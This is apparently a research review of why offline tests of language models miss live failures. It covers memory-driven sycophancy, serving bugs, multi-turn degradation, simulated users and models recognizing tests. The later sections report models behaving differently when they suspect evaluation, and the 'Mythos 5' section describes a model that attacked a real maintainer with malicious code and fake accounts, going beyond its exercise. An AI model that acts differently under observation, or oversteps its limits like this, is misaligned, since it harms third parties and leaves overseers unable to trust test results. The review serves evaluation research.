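Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested that effect with real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used the researchers' chatbot, which ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, as they normally would use one, and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

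Each model answered with no history, with a student's full history, and with a memory profile distilled from that history. The grader, GPT-4o, counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
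| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic of the five models when tested without history, but with a memory profile its sycophancy rate rose to about 75%, far above that of GPT 5.1. A company that used the test without history to choose between these two for a product with memory would have picked the more sycophantic one.

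In three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and the researchers suspect that such instructions matter more than the information about the user. When they replaced the history with irrelevant model-written conversations about factual topics and writing tasks, sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

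The researchers had to build their own memory profiles because the API doesn't give access to the memory features of commercial chatbots. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, came somewhat closer to real products by testing Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial memory systems that developers can add to a chatbot. They generated conversations in which a simulated user held a misconception, then asked the model a multiple-choice question on the same subject. They measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without the conversation.

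GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of moral questions when it had the whole conversation, and on 41.2% when it had only Mem0's notes. Zep did best of the three systems, at 18.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate went from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

The likely cause is that the notes leave out the assistant's objections. Mem0 condensed each moral conversation into a few dozen words, mostly recording what the user had claimed. The rate of sycophancy afterward was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's misconception (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%), but it was only 6.9% when the user had conceded the point. A user who argues with a chatbot and remains unconvinced may therefore find that it agrees with them the next day.

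*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher rates, with a median of about 98% across 18 models and a low of 59% for GPT-5.2. But it is a challenge set, for which the researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also asked each question three times and counted a failure if any answer was sycophantic. If GPT-5.2 had the same chance of failing on every question, a 59% failure rate would mean that only about 26% of its answers were sycophantic, since 1 − 0.74³ is about 0.59.

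Companies can't simply withhold the memories, because users want some of them used. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the memories that closely matched the question, the average rate of sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but the rate of failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests this trade-off with five tasks that check whether a model ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory as it should.

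These studies support adding memory to offline tests of sycophancy, but they can't provide a correction factor for tests without it. With real students' histories, the effect ranged from zero to 45 points, and none of the researchers tested the memory features of ChatGPT or Claude in the form users get.

### Serving faults that tests missed

Products also break in ways that make answers worse without causing an outage. In August 2026, users of the chatbot Grok received nonsensical answers while its developer, xAI, said its services were operational, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). Anthropic's incident log *Model output quality* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which the company traced reports of worse answers from some Claude models to three infrastructure bugs. It closed the incident on September 17, 2025.

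The following month, OpenAI investigated complaints that its coding agent, Codex, had declined. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics had shown a problem. The team found no single large cause, but several small ones. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. More sessions were running long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary, and performance fell with each summary. A bug also made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A random sample of 1,000 sessions would contain only two or three such cases, and a test run on a different setup might contain none. OpenAI moved all its employees to the setup that customers used, so that they would run into the same faults.

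In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported a similar decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes to the product. Customers who used the models through the API were unaffected, so an ordinary API test would not have detected the problem.

The first change, on March 4, lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten waiting times. Anthropic's evaluations did show a slight loss of intelligence, which the company considered worth the gain in speed. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

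The second change contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, leaving the model without the reasons for its actions. A test that runs a new session straight through doesn't trigger the bug. Anthropic's staff didn't notice it either, partly because an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most of their sessions.

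The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

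Faults of this kind also occur in the open-source software that many developers use to run models. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 "silent errors", which make answers worse without any error message, from two popular programs, vLLM and SGLang. One of them cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a common benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers spent months misdiagnosing it. When asked for the cost of a sandwich order, the model answered $29 when it ran correctly and $100 with the bug. A benchmark can catch an error this large only if the evaluator runs it on the faulty software.

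Mistakes in the evaluator's own setup can also cause offline and live results to disagree. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes servers that cut off the end of a long test prompt without warning, and tests that pass the system prompt to the model as if the user had written it. Either mistake can make the model score worse offline than it would in a correctly configured product.

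## Conversations of many turns

A test can use realistic prompts and the complete product but still cover only the first exchange of a conversation. After that, two models that started with the same question receive different inputs, because the user reacts to each model's answers. Suppose a user asks whether to lend their brother money. One model suggests a written agreement, and the user asks for a template. Another gives the less welcome advice not to lend the money, and its conversation becomes harder because the user objects that it doesn't know their brother.

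This can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose model A is sycophantic in 5% of conversations without an objection from the user and 20% of those with one. If users object in 10% of its conversations, its overall rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%.

Model B does better in both situations, with rates of 4% and 18%, but it is blunter, and users object in 30% of its conversations. Its overall rate is

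0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 18% = 8.2%.

An offline test that gives both models the same objections will favor B, while live prevalence will favor A.

Models also tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. A wrong guess in one answer becomes part of the input for the next, and the model may build on it. A single-turn error rate doesn't measure how well a model recovers from its own earlier mistakes.

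The users who keep writing aren't a random sample either. Some people leave because they have what they wanted and others because the answer was useless. Those who stay may have harder problems or stronger opinions. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a medical test built from real patients' series of questions, has 238 questions at each of the first three turns but only 40 at the sixth, so a change in the average score between the third and sixth turns may only reflect which patients remain. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 afterward, and its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8 by the third question. Patients leaving doesn't explain the early drop, but follow-up questions may be harder to answer.

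### Pushback in real conversations

Anthropic's study of personal guidance found that, in live traffic, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. The study also found that users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% on average in other areas.

These figures don't quite fit the study's overall sycophancy rate of 9%. If users pushed back in about 16% of all guidance conversations, the weighted average of the two rates is 0.16 × 18% + 0.84 × 9%, or 10.4%. Rounding could explain about one point of the 1.4-point difference. The rest may come from how Anthropic averaged the pushback rate over different subjects.

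Anthropic thinks that pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. A user with a heated, one-sided story may be more likely to object, and Claude may also be more likely to agree with them from the start. Conversations with pushback are probably longer, which gives the grader more answers in which to find sycophancy. The grader also checked whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, a criterion Claude can only fail if someone challenges it.

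Even if pushback causes the whole nine-point difference in sycophancy, it explains little of the high rate in relationship conversations. Pushback is six percentage points more common in them, which would add only about half a point to their sycophancy rate. The gap is about 18 points, between 25% for relationships and 7% elsewhere. Unless pushback has a much larger effect in relationship conversations than in others, most of the gap must have another cause.

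### Tasks revealed a piece at a time

Conversations can also go wrong when nobody objects. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what happens when users don't state a whole task at once. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, including coding tasks, database queries and arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. In one problem about a boy making snowballs, the user's first message asks only when he will be ready. Later messages give his speed, his target of 60 snowballs and the rate at which the snowballs melt. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

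Across 15 models, the average score was 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given in full in one message. When all the pieces were put into a single message, the models scored 95% as high as they did with the original instruction, so the rewording explains only a small part of the drop.

The format could also change which model did better. On tasks that required calling other programs through an API, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 95.4 with complete instructions and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.9. Over several turns, Claude's score fell to 33.3 and Llama's to 45.5.

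Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times in each format, which let them measure a model's best performance separately from its reliability. In multi-turn conversations, the 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points, so a model could solve a task in one conversation and fail at it in the next. Models often attempted a complete answer too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on that answer even after the user had supplied the facts. When the user repeated all earlier pieces of the instructions at every turn, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it achieved with complete instructions.

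*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that these simulated users are too passive, because they never correct a model's wrong assumption. Laban and colleagues argue that their test probably understates the problem, because their simulated users always eventually provide everything the model needs and real users may not. Both points are reasonable, and the two flaws bias the result in opposite directions, so the 39% is a poor estimate of how much worse models do in live conversations, many of which begin with a complete request.

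Newer models still lose performance in this format, and some lose more than GPT-4o. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale of 0 to 100, scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest score with complete instructions but lost more than Luna over several turns.

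Retrieval doesn't remove the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that performance dropped over multiple turns with every retrieval method it tested, and that methods with similar single-turn results had drops of different sizes. Training can reduce the problem. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a model on conversations the model had produced itself and rewarded it for holding back when it lacked information. This raised its performance on Laban and colleagues' test from 62.6% to 75.1%.

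### Histories the model did not write

To find out how much a model's own earlier answers contribute to these failures, Li and colleagues replaced each of those answers with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again.

The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22.3 points on API calls but fell by 13.3 on coding, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is useful. On tasks graded as right or wrong, 51% of failures became successes and 15% of successes became failures. Some of these answers might have changed on any second attempt, so the researchers also reran 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done badly, with and without the earlier answers. Scores were still about 36 points higher without them.

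Many offline tests supply a finished conversation history, which may come from a script, a human writer or another model, and grade only the next answer. Giving every model the same history makes the comparison fair, but the tested models might not have produced that history themselves. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where a model trained on logged conversations learns from the situations an older model got into rather than those its own answers would create.

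When an evaluation supplies the earlier turns of a conversation, they can make a model look better or worse. *CONFETTI* (2025), which tests API calls in conversation, supplies correct earlier answers and warns that a model can imitate them and score too well on later turns. Anthropic's stress test made Claude look worse, because Claude read old sycophantic answers as its own and tended to stay consistent with them.

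*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compared conversation histories each model had written itself with fixed ones written by GPT-5.5. In one part of the test, models usually did better with the fixed history. They kept nearly all of that gain when the researchers removed the substance of the assistant's answers, so the models' own outdated answers seem to have been the main problem. In another part, where models tended to act too early, the source of the history made little difference. *TurnWise* (2026) found that putting a weaker model's answers in the history changed the scores but usually not the ranking of the models. Histories that a model didn't write may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, even where they make the scores inaccurate.

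### Sustained pressure

Early tests of sycophancy over several turns mostly used fixed scripts. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations with follow-up messages based on persuasive strategies chosen in advance. The benchmark measures how soon a model adopts the user's view and how often it reverses its position.

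*SPINE* (Tang, Wei et al., 2026) replaces the script with a simulated user who reads each answer and responds with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. The user believes either a stereotype or a factual error, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The conversation ends if the model "collapses", which means it asserts the false belief as a general truth.

| Model | Factual errors: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
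|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

A five-turn test would have found no collapse in GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes, but the model collapsed in a fifth of the longer conversations. Gemini and DeepSeek looked equally resistant to factual errors after five turns but were 17 points apart after ten. The figures for factual errors include some cases (2% to 8%) in which the model didn't give the correct answer even at the start.

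These rates can only rise with length, because a conversation that has collapsed stays in the count. Testing whether models get weaker requires looking only at conversations that haven't yet collapsed. Among those about factual errors, GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed in 27% during turns 6 to 10, 15% during turns 11 to 15, 11% during turns 16 to 20 and 17% during turns 21 to 25. The rise from 25% to 65% thus comes from additional chances to fail, not from a higher risk in later turns. Some weakening could still be hidden, because the remaining conversations are probably about the facts the model is least likely to give up.

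DeepSeek collapsed more often when the simulated user could adapt, in 50% of conversations within five turns compared with 20% against SYCON's fixed scripts. Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic, weakening the model's position 44% of the time, compared with 26% for all tactics together. For most of the models that showed their reasoning, that reasoning usually still contained the correct answer when they gave in, so they had not simply lost track of it.

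*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used shorter and more ordinary conversations, each with five user messages and five answers. Eight current models failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 scenarios about sycophancy. Of the failures that the grader cited, 94% came after the first answer. This is partly to be expected, because 80% would come after the first answer if failures were spread evenly, and the scenarios are designed to build up pressure.

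OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates the safeguards. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o's website conversations fit this pattern, becoming worse after turn 15. OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to the news site The Decoder. In 2026, OpenAI reported that summaries of safety-related context had improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in those involving suicide or self-harm.

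### When real people use the model

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested how much depends on the user. The study randomly assigned 1,298 people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their choice. It gave them medical scenarios and asked what condition the patient might have and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor.

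When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details and didn't always adopt the model's correct suggestions. When language models played the patients, they identified a relevant condition about 60% of the time, so a test with simulated patients would have missed much of the problem.

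Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) found a similar mismatch in *ChatBench*. They had people answer 396 questions from the MMLU benchmark, which they could discuss with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, and collected 7,336 conversations. In mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, the models' accuracy on their own poorly predicted how accurately people answered with their help. After they trained a simulated user on some of these conversations, the correlation between its results and those of real people rose by more than 20 points on questions it had not seen.

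The models in both studies are now old, but people still forget to mention symptoms. However, both studies scored the person's final answer, while live prevalence is based on the model's answer, so a patient ignoring good advice doesn't count as a failure.

### How realistic are simulated users?

Most tests that let a conversation develop rely on simulated users because real ones are slow and expensive. A simulated user is usually a language model instructed to play a person with a particular goal. In *FIGS*, the instructions include a personal profile, a texting style and a plan for each message, and the simulator adapts the plan to the answers it gets. In *SPINE*, the simulated user must never concede and must write one colloquial sentence at a time.

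Researchers can check a user simulator by comparing its messages with real ones, by comparing success rates, or by showing people a real and a simulated conversation side by side, as *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) describes. Recent checks have found simulated users too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users were polite in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8% for people.

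For tests of sycophancy, it matters more whether simulated users object at the same moments as real ones. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took ChatGPT conversations from the public WildChat collection in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief. GPT-6 Luna then wrote the user's next message, and another model marked whether the user pushed back in the real and simulated messages. The table covers only users who replied.

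| What the assistant had done | Real users who pushed back | GPT-6 Luna as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's position | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Endorsed the user's position | 8.2% | 27.1% |
| Endorsed a correct position | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed an incorrect position | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users mainly objected when the assistant disagreed with them, whereas the user simulator, Luna, mainly objected when the assistant was wrong, even if it had just agreed with the belief Luna was supposed to hold. When a model endorses a user's mistake, a real user will rarely complain, but Luna will more than half the time, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. A long simulated conversation could therefore make a sycophantic model look better than it is. *SPINE* avoids this by forbidding the simulated user to concede, but few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns.

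The problem varies by simulator. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as real users did, but they pushed back far more often than real users, after 50% and 43% of challenges respectively. Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall pushback rate closer to that of real users but did not make it respond more to disagreement. An evaluator who checks only how often a simulator objects could therefore approve one that objects at the wrong times. Real users also left slightly more often after a challenge, while the simulators rarely ended a conversation. The exact figures are uncertain because language models did all the labeling. One of two alternative graders found almost no difference between Luna and real users in how they responded to disagreement.

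### When simulating more turns doesn't help

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve forecasts of live behavior, but they published no figures for these experiments. In their replays of real conversations, the new model normally writes only the next answer.

This doesn't support single-question tests. The replayed conversations can already contain many turns, including real objections and misunderstandings. They lack only the changes in users' behavior that the new model would cause, which may have little effect on an average over all traffic. Suppose Claude is sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without, and that pushback causes the difference. If a blunter model raises the share of conversations with pushback from 15% to 20%, the overall rate rises from 10.4% to 10.8%, a factor of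 1.04. The researchers' largest errors came from differences between their test environment and the product, and would easily hide a difference this small. Simulated user turns would also add errors of their own.

*SPINE* gives a very different impression because every conversation in it applies sustained pressure, which is presumably rare in live traffic. It can show a model giving in after 20 turns even when replay, using one new answer per conversation, forecasts the average rate in live traffic well.

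Replay should be less accurate when people use a new model very differently from the old one, for example because it is so warm that they talk to it for hours. It may also miss behavior that develops over many exchanges. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 cases of emotional reliance per 100,000 turns and later measured 32.1. The missing turns and the test environment might each explain part of that error, but the published results don't separate their effects for this behavior.

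## Models that recognize a test

A model may also answer differently in a test because it recognizes the test. Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* both for the ability to recognize a test and for a model's stated belief that it is in one.

To see how it can separate offline results from live ones, suppose a test's prompts match live prompts in everything except a telltale cue, such as an exam-like format. Let *a* be the share of test prompts that the model takes for a test, and *b* the share of live prompts that it takes for a test. Let *s* be its failure rate when it suspects a test and *n* its failure rate when it doesn't. Then

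Test rate − Live rate = (*a* − *b*)(*s* − *n*).

Suppose a model fails on 2% of the prompts it classifies as likely tests and 6% of other prompts. If it classifies every test prompt and 5% of live prompts as likely tests, it will fail on 2% of test prompts and 5.8% of live prompts.

Reweighting the test's categories to match live traffic can't correct this. If every prompt carries the cue, every answer comes from a model that suspects a test, and the results contain no information about *n*. If a tenth of the prompts lacked the cue, the evaluator could at least compare the two groups.

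In the formula, recognizing a test biases the result only if it changes the model's behavior. If the model behaves the same whether or not it recognizes the test, *s* equals *n* and the gap is zero. It is therefore important to measure separately whether a model can classify a transcript as a test when asked, whether it says unprompted that it is in a test, and whether this belief changes what it does.

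### Recognition when asked

In their June 2026 paper, Williams and colleagues took all three measurements on GPT-5.2. The model produced answers in real traffic, replayed traffic and a range of ordinary tests. Separate calls to GPT-5.2 then classified each complete conversation as real use or a test. Monitoring models also checked GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test for misconduct such as deceiving its developers) and rated how much these statements had influenced its decisions.

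| Source of conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Unprompted statements | Average influence, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.0006 |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.0003 |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 1.14 |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| Four capability tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0 |

Scheming means covertly working against the developers' wishes, and reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

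The classifier relied mostly on obvious format features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came mostly from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. A student who pastes an exam question into ChatGPT gives the model the same cue as a benchmark, so the live rate already includes any effect of that cue on behavior.

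These percentages probably overstate how often GPT-5.2 noticed a test while working on it, because the classifier received the finished conversation and a direct question.

Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can often tell tests from real use. They asked nine models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.83, or 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work (reported in *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

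*EvalDetectBench* repeats the exercise with 12 newer models, which had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97. This may be because OpenAI's tests were easier to spot than the benchmark's, or because its real traffic was easier to recognize as real.

How often a model classifies transcripts as tests also depends on what it is asked. When Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motivation behind transcripts of some coding and office tasks from benchmarks, it classified at most 5% as tests. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it classified more than 89% as tests. Perhaps a realistic task looks useful even to a model that can tell it comes from a benchmark. A claim such as "the model recognizes 99% of tests" therefore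 applies only to the transcripts and question used to measure it.

### Unprompted statements

The 26.8% rate for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one of the 15 datasets, in which GPT-5.2 had an opportunity to sabotage a safety evaluation. This dataset supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples. In 43.7% of those 6,000, the model wrote that it was in an alignment test, perhaps because the task itself was about evaluations. The rate was about 1.8% across the other 14 datasets combined, and zero in eight of them.

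Williams and colleagues also counted metagaming, their term for a broader kind of reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the model's work. It appeared in 76% of samples from the reward-hacking tests, although GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. In real traffic, the rate of metagaming was 0.12%. A monitor that flags only statements such as "this is probably a test" can therefore miss a model that is reasoning about its grader.

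In live traffic, such statements are too rare to measure precisely. The table's 0.018% equals 18 per 100,000, but the same paper's forecasting study reports 10.3 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2. The study's rate for GPT-5.4 is lower, at 2.2, which may mean that the newer model suspects tests less often in ordinary use, or only that it says so less often.

A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of recognition inside six open-weight models. They compared each model's internal activity on sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used the difference to score other prompts. At each model's best layer, this score separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But on 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty,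 at least 93.9% of each model's outputs stated no awareness of being tested. The internal score was little or no better than a random score at predicting which outputs stated awareness.

An AUROC of 0.7 is modest, so part of the mismatch may come from a crude internal measure. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, avoided this problem by training models to write Python code in a slightly different style during tests. After they removed every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning, its style still differed by 7 percentage points between tests and real use. In a smaller model, the difference was 65 points. Because the researchers trained this habit into the models, the result shows that silent recognition can affect behavior, but not how often it does so in commercial models.

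### Effects on behavior

The average influence rating of 1.14 on the scheming tests is high, given that about three-quarters of the samples contained no statement to rate. The monitors must have rated many of the remaining statements near the top of the scale. But these ratings come from models reading another model's reasoning, and a model that writes "this is a test, so I should be careful" might have been just as careful without the thought. The ratings also don't show whether the influence made behavior better or worse.

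An experiment can show whether a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behavior by changing that belief while keeping the task the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews two experiments that added or removed thoughts about testing in a model's reasoning. Schoen and colleagues found that this changed how often the model acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues found that it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

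Other researchers have intervened on a model's internal activity. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic intervened this way to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to mention testing, and that in some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave when given a tempting opportunity. Abdelnabi and Salem used a similar method on open-weight models in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), and the effect on safety-related behavior varied in size and direction from model to model.

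If a model suspects that someone is checking its conduct, it may behave better than it would with real users, and the test will underestimate the live failure rate. But it may also comply with a harmful request because it suspects that its surroundings are fake and nobody can get hurt, in which case the test will overestimate the live rate. An evaluator who finds that a model recognized the test therefore doesn't know which way to correct the result. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model had mentioned testing so often.

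### Mythos 5 and newer models

An incident in July 2026 let the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, check the excuse that "it was only a simulation". The institute had given Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity exercise with access to the real internet. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

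In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's October report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated. They resumed the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, this time with simulated internet access, and added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with up to 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

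So the model behaved the same way even though its answers changed. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. This isn't certain, because the model's answer to a separate question may not reflect what it assumes while it works. Mythos 5 may still have suspected that the internet was fake. But the finding is a good reason not to dismiss misconduct in a test just because the model called its target simulated, and UK AISI advises evaluators to count such misconduct as important evidence.

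The institute then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

Test recognition makes these results harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Astra might attack less often if it believed the targets were real, but its attacks broke the rules of the exercise regardless.

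The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less than it did, but they were also much more aware of the test, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and identified one 45% of the time when asked afterward. Anthropic found that biased reasoning of the kind seen in Mythos 5 had decreased in its later models, and suspects that changes in training caused this. Its own audits before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5.

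### Sycophancy and hallucination

Tests of sycophancy and hallucination can avoid many of the usual cues because a request for praise for a poem is ordinary, unlike a request to sabotage a safety evaluation. Prompts taken from real traffic, like those in OpenAI's production-like hallucination tests, should look about as ordinary as the replayed conversations, which GPT-5.2 classified as tests slightly less often than it did real conversations. SimpleQA's short factual questions look much more like an exam. A model that takes them for an exam might check its answers more carefully, or it might guess because exams rarely give credit for a blank.

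Judging by their names, the tests in OpenAI's study closest to hallucination were "Literature QA" and "Long-document verification". When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 99.7% and 100% of these transcripts as tests, but its reasoning never mentioned an alignment test or how someone would oversee its work. With about 300 samples in each, the true rates of such mentions are probably below 1%. If the model's behavior changes only when its reasoning explicitly mentions a test, *a* is close to zero and these results are nearly unbiased, but if silent recognition is enough, *a* could be close to 1.

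*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) provides the nearest evidence on sycophancy. It tested 15 models on prompts containing hints about what the user preferred. For 11 of them, fewer than 5% of responses in every condition had reasoning that treated the prompt as a test. The study measured how openly models reasoned about the hints, mainly comparing hints in the user's message with hints returned by a tool. Excluding responses that treated the prompt as a test barely reduced the difference for any model. This suggests that stated awareness of a test doesn't distort such evaluations much, though the study didn't measure how often models flattered users.

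A direct check would give a model the same sycophancy prompts with and without the cue that it is being tested, but removing the cue can be difficult. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rewrote role-play prompts to look more like real use, which shifted an internal measure of recognition by only 30% on average. Starting with a realistic setting may work better. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a test environment, and none of the models they tested could reliably tell its transcripts from real use.

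The GPT-5 launch offers some indirect evidence against a large effect from test recognition. Sycophancy fell less on the sycophancy test than in live traffic. It should have fallen more on the test if gpt-5-main had recognized the test more often than GPT-4o and behaved better because of it. Other differences between the two measurements could still hide a small effect.

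## Grader errors, units of counting and rare behavior

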